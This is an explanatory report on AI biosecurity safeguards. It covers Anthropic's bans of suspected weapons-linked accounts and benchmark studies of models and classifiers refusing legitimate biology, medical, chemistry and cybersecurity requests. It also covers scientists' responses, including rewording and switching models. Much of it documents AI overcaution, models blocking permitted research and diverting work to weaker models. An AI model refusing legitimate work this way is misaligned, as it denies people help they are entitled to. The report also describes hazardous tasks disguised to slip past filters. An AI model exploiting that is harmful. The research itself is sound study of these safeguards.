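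Anthropic banned the accounts anyway. In the two toxin cases, it said this was because the users were in regions where it does not offer Claude. That restriction applies regardless of what a person is working on. According to an NBC News summary quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected that the users in all five cases had ties to a government or military in a barred country, had deliberately tried to hide their location and identity, or both.

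How these cases affect the predictive value depends on the rule being enforced. If the rule is that people in certain countries may not use Claude, the bans were apparently correct. If the question is whether the user was helping to build a weapon, anywhere from none to all five could be true positives. Improving the classifier would not settle that, because the answer depends on what a laboratory or a government plans to do with the results. The classifier hardly intervened in the toxin cases because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work.

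The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) noted that the company did not say how many had such potential. So even among users picked out by their institution, most were doing nothing that worried the company. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips's article for CNN, nevertheless described all 35 or so as having "potentially concerning activity", so its story about bioweapons included scientists doing routine work.

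### The case for acting without knowing

Anthropic argues that because capable offenders disguise their work as routine research, waiting for proof would mean catching only the clumsiest. Scientists may also not know what their own work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If that is right, a scientist who has done nothing wrong can still be working on a dangerous project.

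Two former American officials who reviewed the findings before publication supported the company. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told the Times that AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight". Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, went further than Anthropic by calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He wants companies to let only trusted researchers use AI tools this capable.

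Let q be the chance that a suspicious project serves a weapons programme, H the harm a ban would prevent if it does, and K the harm the ban would do if the project is innocent. A ban is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)K. If q is one in 500, H only has to be more than about 500 times K, and an epidemic would do far more than 500 times the harm of one laboratory losing its chatbot.

But H includes only the harm that the ban prevents, and the cases suggest that this may be small. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher had received mainly clerical help from its weakest models. The operator behind the chikungunya request returned within days of the first bans, and the research continued. Anthropic also shared what it learned with governments, which may have done more good than closing the accounts. If H included harm that the ban doesn't prevent, the comparison would justify banning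 almost anyone who studies a dangerous virus, because one can always imagine a large enough harm.

### Suspicion by country and employer

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thinks the evidence in the five cases is weak and that it is a leap to treat them as proof of a weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens involved already circulate and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Nor does a military institute's involvement necessarily mean the work is offensive, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, he would want to see the scientist's publications and funding source, along with independent evidence that the country has such a programme.

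The same problem affects the evidence of concealment. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it could also mean that scientists want the best tools available. Another expert, whom Gounder did not name, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European counterparts already have. In a country barred from using Claude, honest vaccine researchers and weapons scientists must both hide their location to use it, so a hidden location is almost no evidence of which kind of scientist a user is. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain this way, though a wish to protect unpublished results might account for it.

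Country and employer are still some evidence of involvement in weapons work. If several governments do run weapons programmes, a virologist at one of their military institutes is more likely to be involved than a virologist chosen at random, and ignoring that would also be a base-rate fallacy. But these signals apply to everyone at the institute, and they can affect people well beyond it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including their operations abroad. A toxicologist at a European subsidiary could lose access under that rule without having asked about toxins.

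Anthropic expects to rely more on such signals. Its report concludes that safe access to dual-use biology will "necessarily require account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", a passage also highlighted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). This should help a virologist at a well-known university, because her employer can vouch for her. An equally honest virologist at a small start-up, or at a state laboratory in a distrusted country, cannot clear herself by rewording her question, because the suspicion is based on where she works.

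## How often do AI systems refuse legitimate science?

Several research groups have sent AI models biology requests that an honest scientist, doctor or student might make, and counted how many the models refused. In 2026 the refusal rates ranged from under 1% to over 99%. The rates differed partly because the groups tested different models on different dates, but also because they made very different requests and disagreed about what a model should answer.

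### Short questions

The lowest refusal rates come from short, general questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for which 15 specialists with PhDs wrote 542 questions by hand. The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times. A panel of three AI models judged whether each response contained the substance of what the user wanted, and generic replies counted as refusals.

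SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes 144 questions that the researchers say should be answered for any user. Some are plain biology, while others touch on virology or bioweapons in general terms. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the 144. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, at 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. Both mainly refused questions close to dangerous topics. The paper calls the refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode" for now.

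That conclusion leaves out much of what a virologist does. SecureBio put another 149 questions in a dual-use group, which covers topics such as general methods for engineering viruses and measuring how much of a pathogen is present. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should get answers to these questions but the general public should not. The test is scored as if every user were a member of the public, so a model's score goes up when it refuses a dual-use question. The 144 harmless questions also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the rest, so they are closer to what a student would ask than to what a scientist needs at the bench.

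The same problem affects one of the study's more hopeful results. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous and dual-use questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless ones hardly changed. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful. But Gemini refused more of both the dangerous and the dual-use questions, so the added refusals probably included some questions a working virologist would ask.

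Results look similar for Beam, a newer AI model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, while the models compared with it answered between 97.7% and 100%. Beam refused 67.3% of the dual-use questions.

### Tasks from published research

Refusals are far more common when the request is real research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 61 "routine" tasks from published papers. One asks for 20 peptides that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work done to make antivenom. Another 46 tasks look like ordinary research but hide a hazard in the attached data. One of these asks for help producing a protein whose sequence shows that it is toxic.

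The researchers gave the tasks to ten models working as agents, which could open the files and run analyses. Some models ran under two harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), for a total of 16 configurations. Each configuration tried every task three times. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hidden hazards. The Claude Opus models refused the most in both groups.

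Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than disguised hazardous ones. This is partly a result of the test's design. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", whereas the researchers wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. The result shows that a careful attacker could get past these filters. Many attackers are presumably less careful in ordinary use, so the result doesn't establish that the filters block more honest people than attackers there.

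Most refusals came from the company's filter rather than the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. Across the 16 configurations, those that refused more routine tasks also refused more tasks with hidden hazards, with a correlation of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the wording of a request. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, since a company with a strict filter would refuse more of everything. Stronger evidence is that the filters often blocked a task before the agent had examined the files, which contained the hazards.

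In a second experiment, the researchers told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to judge whether it did. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that its filter blocked. The warning seems to have made the model much more likely to reject legitimate work and only slightly better at spotting hazards.

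This test comes closer than the other biology tests to what a working scientist does, because each routine task cites a published study in which it would have been useful. But the researchers looked for tasks related to dual-use research, so the rates would not apply to, say, a botanist. With only 61 tasks, a different but equally good selection could easily have moved GPT-5.5's 44% by ten percentage points either way. The agents in the test also did not reword requests after a refusal, as a person can.

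Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that an ideal agent might refuse some. They treat the refusal rate as a measure of strictness and point out that a model that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals that published the methods. Many of these refusals would not count as false positives under Anthropic's rule, since the tasks are dual-use.

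### The same model, asked to explain or to design

Differences in model and date cannot explain most of the gap between the two tests. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was among the models that answered about 98% or more of SecureBio's harmless questions. In the same month, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) found that it refused 57.9% of another set of harmless requests. Those requests were single prompts with no files attached, so task length can't explain the difference either.

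Weidener and colleagues asked 18 AI models for help with protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, changing only the target within each set. In one set, the task was to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the requests about harmless human proteins, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 91.5%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or fewer.

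Refusal rates varied widely by type of task. With harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for a common technique for joining pieces of DNA. Three Claude models refused more than half the time when asked to design the pieces, but none refused to program a laboratory robot to join them. So filters appear to block requests to design something new much more often than requests to explain or automate biology. The same AI system could therefore be helpful to a scientist who mostly asks it to explain papers and nearly useless to a protein engineer.

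Some models separated harmless requests from harmful ones fairly well. Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the harmless protein requests but all 15 of the openly dangerous requests that the researchers used as a control. However, it also refused 82% of the prompts describing legitimate research on toxins and the most tightly regulated pathogens, so it too would have refused many requests from a scientist designing antitoxins.

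A new model can also be worse than its predecessor at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this by subtracting the share of harmless requests a model refused from the share of dual-use requests it refused. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all the dual-use requests and a third of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.67. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.23 because it refused more than twice as many harmless requests.

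The way researchers count refusals matters less. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a search for typical refusal phrases with a judgement of what each response actually did. The phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% when the judged rate was 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% when the judged rate was 11.5%. Errors of that size are too small to explain the difference between refusal rates of 2% and 58%.

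### Medical questions and Fable 5

One of the highest rates comes from a test of diagnosing rare diseases. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, by Okonkwo and colleagues, covers eight sets of medical questions, some with images such as X-rays. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions in six of the sets. Its predecessors and GPT-5 refused almost none, except that Opus 4.8 refused 7% of one set of radiology images.

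| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5 correct, when it answered | Opus 4.8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam, text) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam, images) | 400 | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| PathVQA (tissue slides) | 171 | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
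| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | too few answers | 27.4% |

The two accuracy columns do not cover exactly the same questions, so they give only a rough idea of what a user loses. The researchers connected to Fable 5 through their own software, where flagged questions got no answer. In Anthropic's app, most of those questions would have gone to Opus 4.8. Users would have lost very little on the licensing exam, since Opus 4.8 got 95% right. They would have lost more on the specialist exams, because Fable 5 scored 13 to 18 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the questions it answered.

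The refused licensing questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions on that exam, mostly by refusing, and the other three models all got 215 of them right. About 92% of the refused questions came from Step 1, the basic science part of the American exam, although Step 1 made up only 45% of the questions Fable 5 answered.

The researchers tested five explanations for Fable 5's refusals on the rare-disease test. Symptoms linked to death, long lists of symptoms, and questions about mechanisms of disease did not make much difference to whether it refused. The wording of the request did not make much difference either. When the researchers removed the phrases that cast the model as a specialist's assistant and asked only for the likely diagnoses, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before.

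The type of disease mattered most. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only 48.8% from another collection, where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases such as lupus. The paper mistakenly attributes these rates to the original wording, under which Fable 5 refused all but seven cases. The rates instead match the total of 1,011 refusals under the simpler wording, so the contrast between diseases holds only for that wording.

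Even the type of disease did not determine whether Fable 5 answered. Three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, came from the same collection, and Fable 5 answered two and refused one. A doctor could not have worked out from cases like these what the filter allowed.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier had caused the refusals, because the company had described it as a screen for dual-use content and none of this material seemed to be dual-use. Anthropic later admitted that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so the classifier is the most likely cause. Such a broad block would also explain why refusals were more common for basic science than for clinical medicine, but not why they were so much more common for metabolic disease than for lupus.

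These results come from a filter that Anthropic replaced in August. If the 85% cut in biology fallbacks applied evenly, the refusal rate on the licensing exam would fall from 17.4% to under 3%. That is plausible, since exam questions are the sort of material the company wanted to unblock.

The study concerns doctors and medical students more than laboratory scientists. The exception is PubMedQA, in which the model reads the abstract of a research paper and answers a question about its findings. Reading papers is one of the most common things scientists use AI for, and at launch Fable 5 refused one in five PubMedQA questions, even though the abstract was in the prompt.

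### After the August change

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. That day LatchBio, a company that tests AI models on biology and helped to build BioSecBench-Refusal, put the model through 10,552 runs of its own benchmarks. The model refused all the longest tasks and nearly all the tasks on biosecurity and drug development. On one drug test it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Anthropic had said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the new model has the same biological safeguards. LatchBio's results suggest that the warning was accurate.

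Some of the refusals are harder to understand. Fable 5.1 refused to interpret human genomes for signs of disease or to assess how a person's genetic variants would affect their response to a drug. But it never refused a task on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write analysis code or choose a statistical test. A geneticist working on human patients would probably run into the filter far more often than one doing similar work on mice.

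Refusals can also interrupt long tasks. On the biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately. On the other tests, most came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands. In 40% of these late refusals, the model had opened a common type of biological data file. Because the classifiers also check what the model reads, each new file could trigger a refusal. A scientist could word her request carefully and still lose the analysis halfway through because of something in her own data.

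The choice of harness also affected refusal rates. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time under one harness and 16.8% under another. The harness that reduced refusals for Fable 5.1 increased them for Opus 5 on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A published refusal rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of about three for a laboratory that uses the same model through different software. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which may behave differently.

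The best result on BioSecBench-Refusal came from a newer model, xAI's Grok 4.6. LatchBio says the latest version was the only model it had tested that both refused more than half of the hidden hazards and answered more than half of the routine tasks. Nearly all its refusals came from its own reasoning, not a filter. For instance, it would help neutralize a toxin but not redesign one. This is encouraging, but LatchBio's post gives no exact figures, and a model could meet both thresholds while refusing almost half of legitimate research requests.

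### What the companies report

Company figures look much better than most of these results, partly because they measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on Anthropic's early screen, reported that the screen raised refusals on the company's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That figure is an average across all users, but the same screen wrongly flagged about 26% of expert-level chemistry questions.

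Anthropic measured the 85% reduction for Fable 5 "in our testing" across its products, but did not say what share of harmless biology requests the classifier flagged before the change or flags now. If it wrongly flagged 60 of every 100 harmless requests before the change, it would now flag 9. If it flagged 10, it would now flag an average of 1.5.

Anthropic also reported in September that its new model "rarely over-refused benign requests that discussed sensitive topics". But it tested Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards that is available only to approved users, so the result is weak evidence about the filters that ordinary scientists meet. Those filters can account for most refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on a general test of harmless requests that models often reject, the classifier on Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4%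 and the model itself declined a further 6.2%, so testing the model alone would have missed almost three-quarters of the refusals.

Outsiders cannot easily fill this gap. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Cybersecurity

Security researchers, unlike biologists, have measured refusals using prompts that legitimate users actually typed. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from defenders in an American competition where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker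 can use them.

Some of the refusals depended on vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students said that they were on the defending team or had permission (21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they did not). When the researchers removed these explanations from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the models were reacting to the explanations themselves, and not just that students explained themselves when a request was sensitive. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely.

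The study is dated, though, because it tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It also counted vague answers as refusals. Its lasting value is its method, which didn't rely on guesses about what defenders would ask.

The evidence on current models is mostly complaints. AllMind AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain* reports that developers filed more than 30 complaints about mistaken refusals by the model in April 2026. They had previously filed two to seven a month. The model was blocking harmless work in security, software and science, including work by some people whose Anthropic approval for security work did not carry over properly to their software. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* attributes the surge to an updated classifier.

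Thirty complaints are very few for a product with so many users, and new releases attract attention. But Weidener and colleagues independently found that Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless biology requests than the version before it. The complaints probably reflect a real increase in refusals, though they can't show how large it was.

Fable 5 drew similar objections two months later. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had automatically passed his questions about incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This was one expert's early testing, but these are everyday defensive tasks.

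Anthropic has since loosened the filter, so an engineer who moves from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 should meet fewer interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The new model will look for flaws in source code for anyone who asks. But Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and that its filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, so an engineer who moves from Opus 5 should expect more interruptions.

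### Chemistry

There is much less evidence for chemistry. SecureBio lists it as a future addition to its benchmark, and BioSecBench-Refusal covers toxins only as part of biology. The closest to a dedicated test is an older study by Noever and McKee, described by Weidener and colleagues, that used questions about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. But drug laws and chemical weapons are separate concerns, and a filter for one may not cover the other.

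Fable 5 may have restricted chemistry less than biology when it launched. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks basic biology queries due to safety* reports that, in a press test by The Verge, the model handed basic questions about cell membranes and mitochondria to Opus 4.8 but could answer questions on chemistry and cybersecurity. A few simple questions would not show how the filter treats a chemist who studies nerve agents or insecticides. Anthropic's results in organic chemistry don't help either, because the company reports them for Mythos 5.1 and not for the public model.

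## How do researchers react to being blocked or watched?

Refusal tests don't measure what scientists do after a model refuses to help with their work. Most of what we know about that comes from researchers' own accounts in forums, blogs and the press.

A laboratory in Nigeria switched AI models because of restrictions it met while designing a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease that can cause fatal bleeding. The disease had resurged there, and the federal government had called for vaccine research. The laboratory planned to display fragments of the virus on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and needed fragments that suited the strains circulating in Nigeria. Its researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek for help. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and withheld information, but DeepSeek helped with the design. The laboratory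 is now ready to make and test the vaccine candidates.

Several researchers describe running into restrictions on OpenAI's models in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on the company's user forum. An academic writing from Brazil, who had a deadline in August, left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work on a research task overnight. It stopped and displayed a notice about biological security. The academic asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus multiplies in them, and got no answer. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, who uses one of the most expensive plans, wrote that the restrictions limited half of the work.

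Scientists have also complained under their own names. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes two from the days after Fable 5's launch. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, who studies disease at a Gates Foundation institute, reported that it switched essentially every session on his account to Opus 4.8, including one where he had typed only "hello!". In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, said of using the best AI models in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration".

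The named accounts are stronger evidence than the forum posts because anyone can check who wrote them. But Unutmaz and Boyle described what annoyed them, not what they did about it. All the accounts also come from people willing to complain. The complaints probably make blocking look more common than it is, since scientists who get good answers have little reason to post. They probably also understate how common fear is, because scientists who are afraid of attracting attention have even less reason to post, especially on the company's own forum.

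### Switching to another model

Most researchers who say what they did next switched to another model or planned to. The virologist in Taiwan wrote that OpenAI's policy was forcing them to move to other services. A diabetes researcher in the same thread complained that Astra, an OpenAI model, paused for extra thought at every message and occasionally censored harmless ones. That researcher planned to go back to Claude, though others were moving away from it.

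Researchers refused by one AI model can sometimes switch easily to another. In September, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked six models the same question and published the results in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how saponin works. Laboratories use this soap-like plant compound to burst the human cells in a patient's sample, so that an enzyme can destroy the human DNA and leave the microbes' DNA for study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

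Quick graded the answers himself. Opus 5 got 75%, while the best answers from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 85%. DeepSeek's took three and a half minutes and cost five cents. But the same DeepSeek model got only 60% on a lower effort setting, so the setting mattered at least as much as the model. One question graded by one expert isn't enough to rank the models, but it shows that a biologist who is refused may find an equally good answer elsewhere within minutes. In Schauer's calculation, the virologist gains little from asking any one system when the substitutes are this good, so even a slight worry about a mark against her account could send her elsewhere.

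The Nigerian researcher wondered what a safeguard achieves if another system will answer the same question. That depends on whether the other system is as good at the dangerous tasks, and we can't learn that from a question about saponin or a vaccine design.

### Rewording, applying and giving up

People also reword their questions, though this does not always help. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* (May 2026), a user called pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The filter paused the chat. In a new session, the user asked about the virus itself and got an answer, but the filter activated again when the conversation turned to vaccines. Nothing indicates that this user was a scientist, and a virologist would probably know better ways to phrase the question. Famulare's entire message was a greeting, so he had no question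 to reword.

Rewording is harder still when the filter is inconsistent. Constantinides wrote that in a single week Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer", a basic term for a short stretch of sequence, yet freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Scientists can learn to avoid a word that always triggers a refusal, but when refusals are this erratic, a scientist who rewords a question and gets an answer cannot be sure that the new wording made the difference.

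Some researchers tried to get verified access and failed. OpenAI's notice had invited eligible researchers to apply, but the virologist in Taiwan had only a personal account, and the university had no institutional account to apply through. The company's automated help kept repeating the same instructions. Another researcher, who wanted ChatGPT to proofread a finished manuscript, had tried to register as an individual and found that it was "of no help". The immunology student had already given OpenAI proof of identity but could not apply as an individual either.

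None of these people describes giving up on a scientific question. The academic in Brazil was considering cancelling a subscription of about three years. The researcher with the manuscript could still proofread it by hand. The student lost help with half of the work but did not say that any of that work had stopped.

None of these researchers reports avoiding a topic or dropping a line of research. That is the most serious effect screening could have on science, and so far no case has been documented. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that it never happens, because a scientist who drifts towards a safer subject may not think of it as a reaction to an AI system and would have little reason to announce it. But we would also expect to see no cases if most researchers just turn to another model, a textbook or a colleague.

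### Holding back before a block

These researchers were reacting only to blocks. Some now expect more blocks and plan for them, like the academic in Brazil who called the assistant "difficult to rely on". Someone who stops asking because the assistant will probably refuse is making a sensible guess about a product, which is different from stopping for fear of suspicion.

In the best-documented case of holding back in advance, testers withheld private questions from Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation at all, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. But the foundation feared a leak rather than an accusation, and leaking most of a virologist's questions would not harm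 her work.

An anonymous biologist came closer to expressing a fear of being misjudged. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written in June for cremieux.xyz, the biologist imagined every future model having the filters that Fable 5 had at launch, and argued that such models might refuse everything to a user with a history of interest in biology. Famulare's "hello!" makes that worry easier to understand, because someone whose greeting triggers a biology filter may well suspect that the system has marked their account. An oversensitive classifier could produce the same result, and Famulare did not establish the cause. The biologist does not report having withheld any questions, and was willing to criticise Anthropic at length, though not under a real name.

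Scientists got a more concrete reason for fear in September, when Anthropic announced that it had banned working scientists without being sure they meant harm. Outlets including CNN (McPhillips) and CBS News (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026) brought the story to a wide audience. When Constantinides and Quick published their comparison two weeks later, they complained about oversensitive guardrails but did not mention bans, human reviewers or the police. Nobody in the OpenAI thread expressed fear of being reported either. These researchers seem to regard the filter as a nuisance.

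That may be partly because users see the filter but rarely see the monitoring behind it. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) found that every provider examined reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users of this in the interface. Fear could therefore increase if companies explained their practices more clearly, even without changing them.

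### Experiments on what people will tell a chatbot

An experiment can distinguish fear from annoyance, which complaints can't, by changing who participants believe will see their words. The experiments so far have used members of the public and questions that were not about science.

*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg) surveyed 157 people on whether they would join research projects that involved talking to an AI model. Each person judged 12 of 864 project descriptions, which varied in seven ways, including the topic's sensitivity and how long the researchers would keep the data. Longer storage and broader data access made people less willing to take part, while anonymous data and explicit consent made them more willing. Having a company or a federal body manage the model did not make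 people less willing, and they were more willing when their data would help to train or personalise it.

In the experiment, people did not object to every use of their words, and the length of storage mattered more consistently than a general suspicion of companies would predict. If scientists are similar, Anthropic's two-year storage of flagged conversations should deter them more than its 30-day rule. The experiment may exaggerate how readily scientists would withhold questions over storage, since they would lose the answers, while volunteers lost nothing by turning down an imaginary study. But it might understate scientists' fear, because no volunteer risked looking like a weapons developer.

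Kelly, White and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into Key Drivers*, asked 216 Australians, many of them young, to imagine four situations in which they might tell ChatGPT about their health. The participants were significantly less likely to share information when it would identify them, and less likely to share mental health details than physical health details. All of them had read that ChatGPT stores what users type and trains later versions on it. Because the study had no comparison group that hadn't read this, it cannot show whether knowing about storage made people more cautious.

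Still, if scientists behave like these participants, they will leave out identifying details, such as their names, laboratories and projects. A human reviewer would need those details to see that a question about vaccine strains came from a vaccine researcher. Caution could therefore make an honest scientist look more suspicious, and being flagged as a result may make that scientist even more cautious.

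Kelly and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people told AI systems things they would have kept from a doctor, because they did not expect a machine to judge them. A scientist may value the same freedom when asking a naive question outside her field, and would lose some of it on learning that an employee might read the conversation. But Kelly and colleagues note a "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about their data but do little to protect it. A survey that only asked scientists whether monitoring bothered them could therefore find a lot of concern even if monitoring changed their behaviour very little.

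There is some direct evidence that monitoring changes what people write, though it comes from social media. In Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher describes a study in which some participants posted less often, expressed less emotion or chose more "appropriate" language after becoming aware that their social media use was being observed. This fits Penney's view that people who feel watched conform as well as fall silent. But people posting on social media have an audience and an image to maintain, which is much less true of someone asking an AI about laboratory technique.

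Before AI assistants existed, the National Academies invited 10,000 American life scientists to say whether worries about dual-use research had changed how they worked, and 1,570 replied. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable sample the equivalent question about AI screening. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) asked chatbot users in Britain whether they had tried to get an answer after a refusal, and why, but it covered the general public. BlueDot Impact's *Enhancing biosecurity with AI agents* describes interviews in which biosecurity researchers discussed the shortcomings of the AI models they use, a topic more likely to bring up complaints about refusals than admissions of fear.

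### What a block costs

The researchers who complained mostly wrote about lost time. How much they lose depends on whether anyone is there when the model refuses. A scientist at her desk can send the question to another model in a minute or two, but an agent that stops at midnight, as the Brazilian academic's may have done, can waste the whole night. The delays that annoyed the diabetes researcher are minor by comparison. If an extra check added five seconds to each of 100 messages a day, the delays would total about eight minutes.

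Some scientists also get weaker answers, especially if a fallback sends their work to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference doesn't measure the loss exactly, but Opus 4.8 alone also did worse than Fable 5, at 15.8%.

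Changing models in the middle of a task also makes scientific work harder to repeat. At launch, Fable 5 could begin an analysis in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Opus 4.8 could finish it. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Professional testers noticed the problem because their job is to compare models, but they had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. A biologist who did not know to look might write in a paper that Fable 5 had analysed her data when a weaker model had done half of it. A colleague who repeated the analysis might trigger the filter at a different point, or not at all, and get a different result without knowing why.

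A scientist who deliberately switches models at least knows which one she is using, but she may have to trust another company with unpublished results. Running an open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers would avoid this, although the largest models need expensive hardware. Constantinides and Quick reached their model through OpenRouter, an online service that passes requests to many models. That was harmless for a general question about saponin, but a laboratory with a patent application or patient data would first have to check another set of data storage rules.

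Large institutions have better options. Anthropic is building a system that keeps monitoring data under the customer's control, but only for enterprise customers, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The forum posters mostly used personal accounts, which one of them called the most common arrangement in the life sciences. The virologist in Taiwan said that researchers there often pay for AI themselves because their universities have no budget for it. For them, using a backup model can mean paying for a second subscription.

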